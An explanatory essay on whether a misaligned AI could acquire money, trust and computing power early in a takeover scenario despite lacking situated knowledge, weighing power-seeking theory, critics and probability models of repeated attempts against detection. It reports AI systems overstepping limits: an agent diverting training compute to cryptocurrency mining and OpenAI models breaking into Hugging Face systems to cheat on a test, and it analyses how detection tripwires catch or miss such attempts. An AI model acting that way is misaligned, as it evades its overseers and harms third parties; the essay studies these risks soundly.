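# Whether an AI Could Acquire Money, Trust and Computing Power While Knowing Little About the World

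## The question and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power that people cannot take back. Accounts of a takeover often begin with a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) earning money, winning people's trust and acquiring computing power. Critics doubt that an AI would get even that far. They argue that an AI with little real-world knowledge would misjudge people and institutions from the start, and that its mistakes would expose it. Defenders reply that these early stages require little such knowledge, because an AI can fail at them many times and still gain overall. A third view is that an AI could learn what it lacks along the way or get it from other sources.

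The answer affects whether society would get an early warning. An AI that could not earn its first money without making public mistakes would give governments evidence of the danger while the damage was still small. If its early mistakes do little to set it back and nobody recognises them, governments must still choose between acting before the evidence is clear and leaving people exposed while they wait for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma".

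Early writers on AI safety mostly expected no such warning. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they thought things would go from apparently fine to lost rather quickly. The essay gives several reasons for thinking this less likely now, one of which concerns knowledge. Current AI systems can be excellent in one field and poor in the next, so a system might overrate itself, misunderstand an important constraint and fail in a way that people notice. How likely such a failure is depends on what the early stages require.

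### Takeover scenarios and their early steps

A takeover scenario is a published story that sets out, step by step, how AI systems could come to hold power that humans cannot take back. Policymakers more often speak of "loss of control", which overlaps with takeover but is not the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without any AI being in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through disruption alone. In a takeover scenario, the AI has to gain power.

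The early steps are the parts of such a story in which an AI gains money, trust or computing power before it attempts anything decisive. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists what an AI would have to do on its own to spread and adapt: make money (by freelance work or cybercrime, for example), turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines, and recognise a failing strategy and change it. The list does not include trust, which an AI needs whenever a person has to agree to something, such as hiring it, lending to it or letting it into a computer system.

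In these stories, money, trust and computing power are instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps the agent achieve other goals, just as most people want money for what it buys.

### General and situated knowledge

"Knowing little about the world" can mean lacking general knowledge or lacking situated knowledge. General knowledge is what a reader can learn from public text and apply in most places. Situated knowledge concerns particular people, places, organisations and current conditions, and little of it is written down.

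A small supplier is waiting for a customer to pay. Anyone who has read a bookkeeping manual knows that invoices carry a number, an amount and a due date, and that larger sums often need a second signature. They can't learn from the manual who gives that signature at this customer's office, or that she is away until Thursday and phones every new supplier before she pays. A clerk who has worked there for a month knows all this, but it wouldn't help him at the firm next door.

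Kinniment and colleagues recorded a case of an AI that had plenty of general knowledge but lacked situated knowledge. In one of their tests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had to write a deceptive email to a particular university student, who had consented to take part. The agent wrote a plausible, flattering invitation, but it had researched somebody else with the same name and personalised the invitation to that person. Systems of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the episode is poor evidence of what an AI would get wrong now. It does show that an AI can have one kind of knowledge without the other, since being better at writing invitations would not have helped the agent identify the right student.

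The border between them depends on what the AI can access. An AI connected to a company's email and calendars can look up who approves invoices there, while an AI with access only to the open internet would have to guess or ask.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the early steps often mix up three questions: whether resources would be useful to an AI with almost any goal, whether an AI could get them while knowing little, and whether anyone would see and understand its failures along the way.

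Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the thesis that an agent that pursues goals strongly enough will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because doing so helps with almost any objective (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from the thesis that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a machine superintelligence. The thesis is still disputed, and Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to investigate whether it is true. Even if it is, the fact that resources would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent can acquire them. Bostrom could set this gap aside because he was writing about superintelligence, which by assumption is very good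 at getting what it wants. For an AI that is clever but badly informed, the main question is whether it could get the resources.

Whether a poorly informed AI could obtain resources is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between money, trust and computing power. There was little direct evidence until recently. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 and found only two on autonomous replication, the ability closest to the early steps, and their findings conflicted. They rated the evidence "speculative" and warned that the systems in those studies were already a generation behind the best ones.

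The critics' argument requires that ignorance cause failures and that someone notice those failures and intervene as a result. An AI could fail nine times in ten and still gain resources from the tenth attempt if nobody noticed the failures. The defenders must show that attempts would succeed often enough to make up for the failures, because hiding failures does not by itself gain the AI anything.

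### When a step forgives ignorance

A forgiving step is one that can succeed overall although most attempts fail, because attempts are cheap, repeatable and rarely punished. A step has to pass four tests to count as one:

1. An attempt costs little compared with what a success brings in.
2. The AI can repeat it, which means that there are many clients, lenders or servers to try and not just one.
3. Results come back fast, so that one attempt can inform the next.
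4. A failure does not bring down the rest.

Bidding for small translation jobs online passes all four, at least in theory. A bid takes seconds, there are plenty of clients, most of them answer within days or never, and a client who says no does not usually tell the others. Applying for a banking licence does badly on all four. The application is expensive, it goes to one regulator, the decision takes months, and the regulator keeps a record of any refusal.

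Some arithmetic shows why the last test matters so much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of only 1%, five hundred attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This is the intuition behind the defenders' reply, and it is correct under these assumptions.

Now suppose that each failed attempt also has some probability *d* of ending the whole enterprise, because someone investigates and shuts everything down. If the AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or is shut down, its chance of succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With a success rate of 1%, the AI succeeds about 91% of the time if one failure in a thousand is fatal, about 50% if one in a hundred is, and about 17% if one in twenty is. These figures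 are invented, but in real cases too, the AI's chances depend on how its success rate compares with the rate of fatal failures, so the success rate alone isn't enough to judge them.

Fatal failures are most likely at tripwires, which are checks, such as identity checks or fraud alerts, where a mistake brings scrutiny. A clumsy bid for a translation job loses one client, but a name that does not match its identity document may lead a bank to freeze the account and review all its past transactions. The best-known tripwires in finance are "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks and many other firms use to establish who a customer is. These checks are part of broader anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require firms to monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

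Another weakness of the first formula is that it assumes attempts are independent. In a shared-cause failure, many attempts fail together because they all rest on the same false belief. For example, an AI might send out ten thousand offers that depend on buyers in some trade paying in advance. If those buyers never do, every offer will fail. If there is a 40% chance that the belief behind all the attempts is wrong, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 60%.

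AI systems seem especially prone to this, because copies of one model have the same gaps. The Safety Report notes that in ordinary products, a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. A thousand copies of a misinformed AI therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. Fast results are the obvious remedy, because a long run of identical failures is a sign that some shared belief is wrong. But they help only an AI that can recognize that sign, so the ability to drop a failing strategy, the last item on Kinniment and colleagues' list, matters as much as the ability to earn.

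### What makes a failure visible

A visible failure is one that someone notices, traces to an AI and acts on. Critics often use examples that meet all three conditions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. They say that if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They would, because the robot is in plain sight, is obviously a robot and has an owner who can switch it off. Software on the internet may fail unseen, with no obvious sign that it is an AI and no owner who can switch it off.

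Two real incidents show that the parts can occur separately. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, describes the first, which happened while the report's team was training an AI agent named ROME. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised an alarm about traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team had noticed the problem but at first took it for a conventional security issue, such as a faulty setting or an outside intruder. After matching the times of the alerts against its training records, the team found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Nobody had asked the agent to mine anything. It had diverted computing power away from its own training, and the team responded by building new safety data to train such behaviour out. The failure was therefore visible in the full sense, but the team owned the servers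 and had complete logs of what the agent did. An outsider looking at the same traffic would have had no particular reason to suspect an AI.

The other incident took place in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' skill at exploiting software flaws. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test, so they were not trying to gather power. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Some of OpenAI's own staff had seen signs weeks before anyone took effective action. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper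 problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists several missed chances, going back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board where the agents were coordinating.

People can trace an action to an AI and still misunderstand why the AI did it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later saw that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to publish. California and New York both require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but as Booth explains, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI's clumsy first attempts to earn money would fall far below those thresholds.

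The requirement that someone act is the hardest of the three to define. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an alarming event that stops short of catastrophe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that people define the term circularly, saying that the event that will convince them is whichever one does. The definition of a visible failure avoids this circularity only if "acts on" means something an outsider can check, such as closing an account, stopping a training run or changing a rule.

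What counts as a warning shot also depends on the scale of the action it must prompt. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets a much stricter standard because it concerns what would move a whole society to act. The event must also be sudden and unexpected, it must turn people against further AI development, and a workable policy must already be available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anything will meet such a standard. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the response to the warning signs so far as "a collective shrug".

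Most responses to an AI's early mistakes would be smaller and more routine than anything these writers have in mind. For example, a bank might notice a false document and close the account, but record the case as ordinary fraud. It would then have responded to the AI's failure without anyone learning that an AI was involved.

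## The case that early steps forgive ignorance

Defenders of takeover scenarios point out that money is useful even to someone who has not decided what to buy. Similarly, they argue, an AI would have a reason to gather money, trust and computing power long before it knew how it would use them, and it could leave the detailed learning until later. They must also show that a badly informed AI could get these things. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the claim that an AI would have a reason to gather resources for almost two decades, some of them with formal proofs. The claim that a badly informed AI could succeed is less developed, and people have argued it mostly in essays and online discussions.

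### Why an agent would want resources it cannot use yet

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of useful things includes survival, resources, stable goals, greater intelligence and better technology. He thinks that even a very modest goal could lead to endless accumulation, provided that the AI doesn't have to give up anything that matters to it to gather the extra resources. For example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend any further resources on repeatedly checking the count.

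Economists had already studied why people keep their options open. In 1979, David Kreps analysed how people choose between menus. Someone who books a restaurant for tomorrow may prefer one that serves both fish and steak, because she does not yet know which she will want. Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy showed in 1984 that a flexible position is worth more to people who expect to learn more before they must commit.

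Ignorance can make money more attractive. Suppose an AI will need one of ten services next year, all equally likely, and can buy any of them for $80 today or $100 next year. If it knows which one it will need, it should buy today and save $20. If it has no idea, an early purchase has a 90% chance of being useless, so it should keep the money. Buying early makes sense only if the AI is more than 80% sure of its choice.

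But the economics supports gathering flexible resources first only if the AI expects to learn more before it spends them. An AI that will be just as ignorant next year gains nothing by waiting, and might as well make its guess now at the lower price.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. A reward function sets the size of those rewards, so it serves as the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

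They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for each state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

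If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3. With three states it can expect 3/4, and with nine, 9/10. Each additional state raises the expected reward, but by less than the one before.

The main proof compares two branches of a fork, where the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards between matching states produces another reward function that makes going right better. At least as many reward functions therefore favour going right as going left, and in this sense most reward functions favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, most reward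 functions favour avoiding shutdown, because no other state can follow it. In Pac-Man, staying alive is the better policy under most ways of scoring the game, including ones very different from the real score.

The word "most" here refers to ways of rearranging rewards and is not a forecast about the AIs that companies will build. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents gather resources at other agents' expense. Their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite models, and they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. The restriction to optimal policies matters a great deal for the early steps, because an optimal policy already suits its environment. The theorems therefore do not show how an agent with false beliefs about its environment would fare.

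### The objections of Gallow and Thorstad

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires, and works out what she would rationally choose. In a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. When she has more acts to choose from, or a series of decisions to make, he finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

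The preference for further choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow warns against equating it with a desire for power or even for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more decisions. Some critics reply that no action in Gallow's models resembles gathering resources for later use, which is the behaviour in dispute. They have a point, but it only weakens his case against the thesis and does not prove the thesis.

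In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that resources help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue them. Bostrom's definition combines the two. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

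Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), tests the counting argument with an invented place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem now favours entering it. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike, counting them is a poor way to predict what it will do. But if the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

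These objections weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the case for the early steps. An AI can want money without wanting to rule the world, just as Thorstad can want his monthly salary. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis against both critics. He concludes that it contains some truth but may predict little, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He expects the thesis to predict more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI taking its early steps is far from having that chance, so the thesis is a weak guide to what it would do. Takeover scenarios can still assume an AI that wants resources, but their defenders need to show that it would succeed in getting them.

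### Wanting resources and getting them

Gallow uses himself to show that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. The decision to pursue something depends on what it would take and the odds of success, and a badly informed agent may get these wrong.

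Bostrom expects a superintelligence with no rivals to gather resources without limit, because advanced technology would make them easy to obtain. But he writes that agents without such technology may often not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others as powerful as themselves. An AI at the start of a takeover scenario is in both positions, because it has little equipment of its own and people already own nearly everything it might want.

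One of the earliest formal models of power-seeking is what Thorstad calls the Regional Allocation Model. In this model an agent moves resources between regions of a universe, and a "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns everything the agent invests in a region and sometimes more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere, every best plan draws resources from that region. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that cheap lunches exist, and the question here is whether a newcomer with little knowledge could find any in the real economy.

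### Ordinary ability, many routes and many copies

One argument is that the early steps are not hard. In an online discussion of AIs that survive and spread on their own, one participant said that most humans could do the tasks involved in buying computing power. Another thought the whole undertaking would need the skills of a decent, though not amazing, software engineer, and the first said this was probably right. Both levels of skill are well below genius. Plenty of people rent equipment or find paid work without understanding the institutions they deal with.

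The comparison with people supports the defenders' case less than it seems to. Ordinary people have advantages in these tasks that they rarely notice, such as a name that matches their documents, a home address and former employers who will vouch for them. A better comparison might be someone who has just arrived in a foreign country with no papers. Tasks that almost anyone can do also usually pay little, because so many people can offer the same service. The participant who called the tasks easy was arguing for less concern, since an AI that could do such easy tasks might still be far from able to do serious damage.

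Another argument is that there are many routes to power and only one has to work. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, lists seven techniques that a power-seeking AI might use, including hacking, persuasion and developing new technology. For money alone, it suggests theft, investing, high-speed trading, selling products or services, and influencing wealthy people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that any particular story becomes very unlikely after a few steps, but think the outcome can be easier to predict than the route because many routes lead to it.

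Trying several routes can make success likely even if each route will probably fail. Seven independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one works. But the routes may share a step, such as opening a bank account, and then the overall chance can be no higher than the chance of getting past that step. A false belief that affects every route limits the overall chance in the same way.

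A third argument relies on the number of AIs. It assumes they are no more capable than people but can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By one rough estimate, if the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, so their numbers might reach billions.

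The argument compares these copies to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People should worry about such a population, the argument goes, so they should also worry about an equal number of AIs without bodies. The comparison is relevant to ignorance because these humans would begin with a lot of general knowledge about Earth but very little situated knowledge. Most readers would probably still find them frightening, which suggests that few people consider a lack of situated knowledge a decisive obstacle.

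But the fear comes partly from assuming that these outsiders are as capable as people in every respect, including at learning about an unfamiliar place. The argument better supports the claim that ignorance need not last than the claim that it does no harm. In its main version, companies create most of the copies because doing so is profitable, and put them to work throughout the economy. These AIs start out with jobs and computing power, and their numbers and influence grow while they behave well. They would still need somewhere safe from shutdown, but they would already have much of what the early steps are meant to provide. An AI that starts with nothing, outside any company, can't count on these advantages.

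### A model of repeated attempts

The defenders' best answer to low pay and poor odds is to try a great many times. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *V* when it does, and costs *c* either way. Before any risk of disaster, the expected gain from *n* attempts is

*n*(*pV* − *c*).

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, and one in a thousand succeeds and brings in $500. An attempt then earns 50 cents on average, for a gain of 40 cents. After 100,000 attempts, the AI is about $40,000 ahead, although 99.9% of them have failed. Luck matters little over that many attempts, because the AI can expect about 100 successes and its total gain will usually be within $10,000 of $40,000. The AI could also be much worse at its work and still make money. If it succeeded half as often, it would gain $15,000, and it would break even at one success in 5,000.

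The defenders' most persuasive argument is that an AI could misjudge nearly everyone it approached and still make money, as long as the people who turned it down took no further action.

Now let each attempt also carry a probability *q* of ruin, a fatal failure that costs the AI its earnings as well. The chance of getting through *n* attempts without ruin is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in a million, the AI has about a 90% chance of completing its 100,000 attempts. If *q* is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.005%. If ruin means losing everything, the expected gain falls from $40,000 to about $36,000 in the first case and about $2 in the second.

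The argument therefore depends more on *q* than on *p*. Both values of *q* would look negligible in a single attempt, but one barely affects the plan and the other destroys it. These figures are invented. Mass fraud, where people already make millions of attempts, offers better evidence of how often failures lead to ruin.

An AI that knew *q* could protect itself by stopping early. If ruin means losing everything, it should stop after about 1/*q* attempts. If *q* is one in ten thousand, it should stop after 10,000 attempts, with a 37% chance of keeping a $4,000 gain, or about $1,500 on average. If *q* is one in a million, it could make a million attempts and keep about $147,000 on average.

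However, an ill-informed AI is unlikely to know *q*, and it would learn it only slowly from experience. It can estimate *p* by counting successes over a few thousand attempts, but it can't count ruins the same way, because the first one ends the enterprise. Even 100,000 attempts without ruin would justify 95% confidence only that *q* is below about 3 in 100,000. If *q* were that high, the next 100,000 attempts would end in ruin about 95% of the time. For a better estimate, the AI would need to know how banks, police forces and hosting companies notice problems and share what they find, and much of that is situated knowledge.

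Defenders can reply that one disaster need not end the whole effort. Suppose a hundred copies make 1,000 attempts each, and a disaster stops only the copy that caused it. Even with *q* at one in ten thousand, about 90 of the hundred would finish. This helps only if investigators cannot trace the other copies from the one they catch, which is doubtful when all the copies run the same model and make similar mistakes. It is also doubtful that *q* would stay the same as the number of attempts grew. In the discussion about computing power, the participant who thought computing power was easy to buy also argued that a group of rogue AIs is easier to detect and shut down the more labour it has. If that is right, making more attempts to compensate for a low *p* also raises *q*.

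## The case that detailed knowledge is needed from the start

Critics of takeover stories doubt that an AI could make up for ignorance by trying more often, but they disagree about when ignorance would stop it. Some expect it to fail late, when it has to develop weapons or take over whole industries, and they could be right even if earning money and winning trust were easy. Others argue that ignorance would be an obstacle as early as the first sale or conversation.

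### Critics who expect the failure to come late

Sokolsky (2022) wrote *Contra EY* in reply to a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs microscopic machines and kills everyone with them. Sokolsky objects that truly new technologies only work after long trial and error. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years after that. LEDs took at least 30 years to go from the laboratory to commercial lighting. Until an AI has capable robots, it needs people to carry out its experiments, so Sokolsky expects it to depend on them for at least 30 years. One reader replied that such histories include long periods when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

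This dispute doesn't concern the early steps, in which an AI acquires money, trust and computing power. Sokolsky predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can) will appear around 2040, live peacefully alongside people for a few years, and then spend decades persuading them to let it run global supply chains. An AI that managed this would have won an enormous amount of trust without being stopped. Sokolsky also points out that making a pencil takes loggers, miners, shippers and millions of other workers, whom an AI could not quickly replace. But an AI, like anyone else, could buy a pencil without knowing how people make one.

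In an older online exchange, one participant suggested that earning money might serve an AI better than hacking. Another replied that money is hard to use. They argued that an AI could not simply build a huge company behind false identities, because running a company with real people takes knowledge of the world, feedback and a lot of time. They did not see how an AI could create a new Intel or Apple within a few years without its creators noticing.

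Under this objection, the AI might still get the money, but the money would be worth less to it. If an AI has earned $40,000 and pays twice the going rate for everything because it doesn't know the going rate, it gets $20,000 worth of goods, which is still a gain. It would do much worse if it hired people who then worked out who was paying them. The same participant thought that an AI could not hide its plans because its creators could inspect its algorithms. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this may not be enough protection, since OpenAI's staff could inspect the company's models and still acted too late.

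### Defects, and the AI that moves too soon

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal expects AI systems to make mistakes at every stage. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal infers that AGI will have flaws because all people have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs. Developers will remove the flaws that spoil an AI's main work but miss many of the others. Similarly, the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories without harming his chess. An AI may also be unable to repair its own flaws, because it would have to rely on flawed reasoning. For example, an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat will respond to further evidence only with more elaborate conspiracy theories.

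One commenter replied that companies will train AIs in strategic planning, cybersecurity, getting people to do things and running large organisations. The commenter argued that running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. This reply is strongest for the early steps. Businesses want AIs that can find customers, write offers and manage servers, so developers have good reason to find and fix flaws in those skills.

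But they fix them for an AI that works inside a business. Such an AI has an employer with a registered name and a bank account, and a manager to ask when something looks odd. An AI acting alone for the first time has none of these, and it may never have learned in training how much it relied on them.

A later essay, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024), argues that a single premature attack could alert everyone. The title refers to a player in an online game who charged in before his team was ready. A toy simulation starts with 1,000 malevolent AIs that secretly gather resources. Each needs ten years of preparation but has to estimate this for itself, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, which is still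 too soon.

The simulation covers the decisive attack and assumes that all 1,000 AIs can gather resources unnoticed until then. Titotal's accompanying imaginary history covers the early steps more fully. In it, the first rogue chatbots try to break into bank accounts or persuade people to "let them out", and are laughably bad at both. People dismiss them as shoddy malware, and governments ban most AI development only after many deaths and several rounds of attacks. The chatbots fail early, as the critics expect, but their failures are not fully visible because nobody recognises the chatbots for what they are. Titotal considers whether feeble attacks might lull people into a false sense of security, and answers that people would catch on if the attacks kept getting stronger. That is plausible, but it means that the warning comes from a series of failures rather than the first.

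### Persuading people and keeping the money

Another critic, writing online in 2022, focuses mainly on scientific research and weapons but also raises two difficulties that could stop an AI earlier, one of which is persuasion. People learn social skills through years of contact with others, and many intelligent and wealthy people never become good at them. It is unclear how developers would train an AI to manage large numbers of people, or why they would want to. The critic adds that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through their presence and accomplishments, and doubts that text or video could inspire such loyalty. An AI that used a human front man would come to depend on him.

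A commenter answered that AIs would pick up these skills by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people, and that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne. Napoleon is also the wrong standard for the early steps, because an AI looking for its first client only needs somebody to accept a quote, which doesn't require the ability to lead an army.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, makes the more modest assumption that an AI can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist. It argues that speed, memory and planning would still make such an AI dangerous. But the essay defines AGI as having a far more accurate picture of the world than any human has, at least in the areas that matter for competing over resources. It therefore gives little support to the claim that an AI could be dangerous while knowing little about the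 world.

Nintil also doubts that persuasion can overcome what people already want. Hitler could exploit Germany's anger after the First World War, but no amount of skill would have convinced the country that only paperclips mattered. If that is right, an AI has to offer people something they already want, so it has to know what they want.

The 2022 critic also objects that governments can freeze assets and block transfers. Even an AI that was excellent at earning could lose everything it had gained in a single freeze. But banks and governments need some reason to suspect an account before they freeze it, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely an ill-informed AI would be to give them one.

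### Knowledge that public text leaves out

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described the knowledge an outsider lacks. He contrasted scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Practically everyone has some knowledge of this second kind that nobody else has. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, so he has to know which ships have room each week.

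The central planners Hayek argued against were in much the same position as an AI that has read everything in print. They could collect statistics, but compiling them meant lumping together goods that differed in location or quality, and a particular decision might depend on those differences. The details also kept changing, so a ship with spare room would have sailed before anyone could publish that it had space.

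The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a different reason to doubt that reading is enough. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering into a fall. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the formula that relates the curve they must take to their speed and lean, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. Readers cannot learn a skill from what experts write if the experts cannot put that skill into words.

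In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that people gain by working in a particular setting. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean still hands over to a local pilot near the harbour. Scott also describes how workers can bring a business almost to a halt by following every written rule exactly, because the business depends on habits and shortcuts that the rules leave out. An AI that learned about organisations from their manuals would not know these habits and shortcuts.

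All three wrote before computers could learn complex skills from huge numbers of examples, a development that has weakened Polanyi's argument most. Another of his examples was recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. Software can now do it too, having learned the patterns from many photographs without anyone explaining them. A learning system needs records of people using a skill more than it needs explanations, and much office work leaves plenty of records, such as emails, computer code and customer-service conversations.

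Part of Scott's argument still holds. A model trained on thousands of frank accounts of office life could learn that firms ignore some of their own rules, and even which kinds they tend to ignore. It would still not know which rules a particular firm ignores.

Hayek's argument holds up best. Records of the past don't show which ships have room this week, so more training text will not supply that knowledge. An AI needs current information or help from a person who has it. The third view, that an AI can learn or borrow what it lacks as it goes, depends mainly on how easily it could get either.

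Hayek also gives defenders one of their best replies, since much of his essay is about how prices let people act sensibly while knowing very little. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without having to find out whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Similarly, an AI can compare the prices of two servers without knowing anything about the companies that own them. But prices help it more as a buyer than as a seller. The AI can look up what a server costs, but it still has to find something that a stranger will pay it to do. Trust has no listed price, so prices don't help the AI acquire it.

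### When one false belief spoils every attempt

Missing knowledge is most damaging to the defenders' arithmetic when it leads to a shared-cause failure. If the belief behind an AI's whole plan is false with probability *r*, and each attempt otherwise succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is

*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

More attempts shrink only the second term, so the chance of total failure never falls below *r*.

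The AI in the earlier example can expect to gain $40,000 from 100,000 attempts at 10 cents each. If its plan has a 40% chance of resting on a false belief, the AI has a 60% chance of roughly that gain and a 40% chance of losing the $10,000 it spent. The average is still a gain of $20,000, but an AI that is starting out may not have $10,000 to lose.

Small doubts also add up. If a plan depends on five independent beliefs, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

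Copies of one model will share an error when it comes from something they have in common, such as their training data, their instructions or a website they all consult. If a marketplace changed its rules after their training ended, every copy that relies on memory will break the new rules in the same way. But one copy may misread a figure in a long document when the others don't, because chance plays some part in how these systems produce answers. Copies will also diverge if they work with different customers and keep separate records. The gaps expected from Hayek's argument, such as outdated prices and changed procedures, are mostly ones that copies would share.

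Those who think an AI could succeed while knowing little about the world have a good reply, which is that it can try several routes. However, a model that misjudges how people respond to strangers may make the same mistake on every route.

The other reply is that the AI can cheaply find out whether its belief is false. Suppose it initially sees a 40% chance that the belief is false, and knows that a sound plan succeeds once in a thousand attempts. After 5,000 failures in a row, at a cost of $500, it should be 99% sure that the belief is false. But this works only if the AI had real doubts at the start. If it had put the chance of being wrong at one in a billion, it should still think after the same 5,000 failures that it had been unlucky. This is the same problem that titotal's flat-earth AI has, and such an AI would keep spending money on a plan that could never work.

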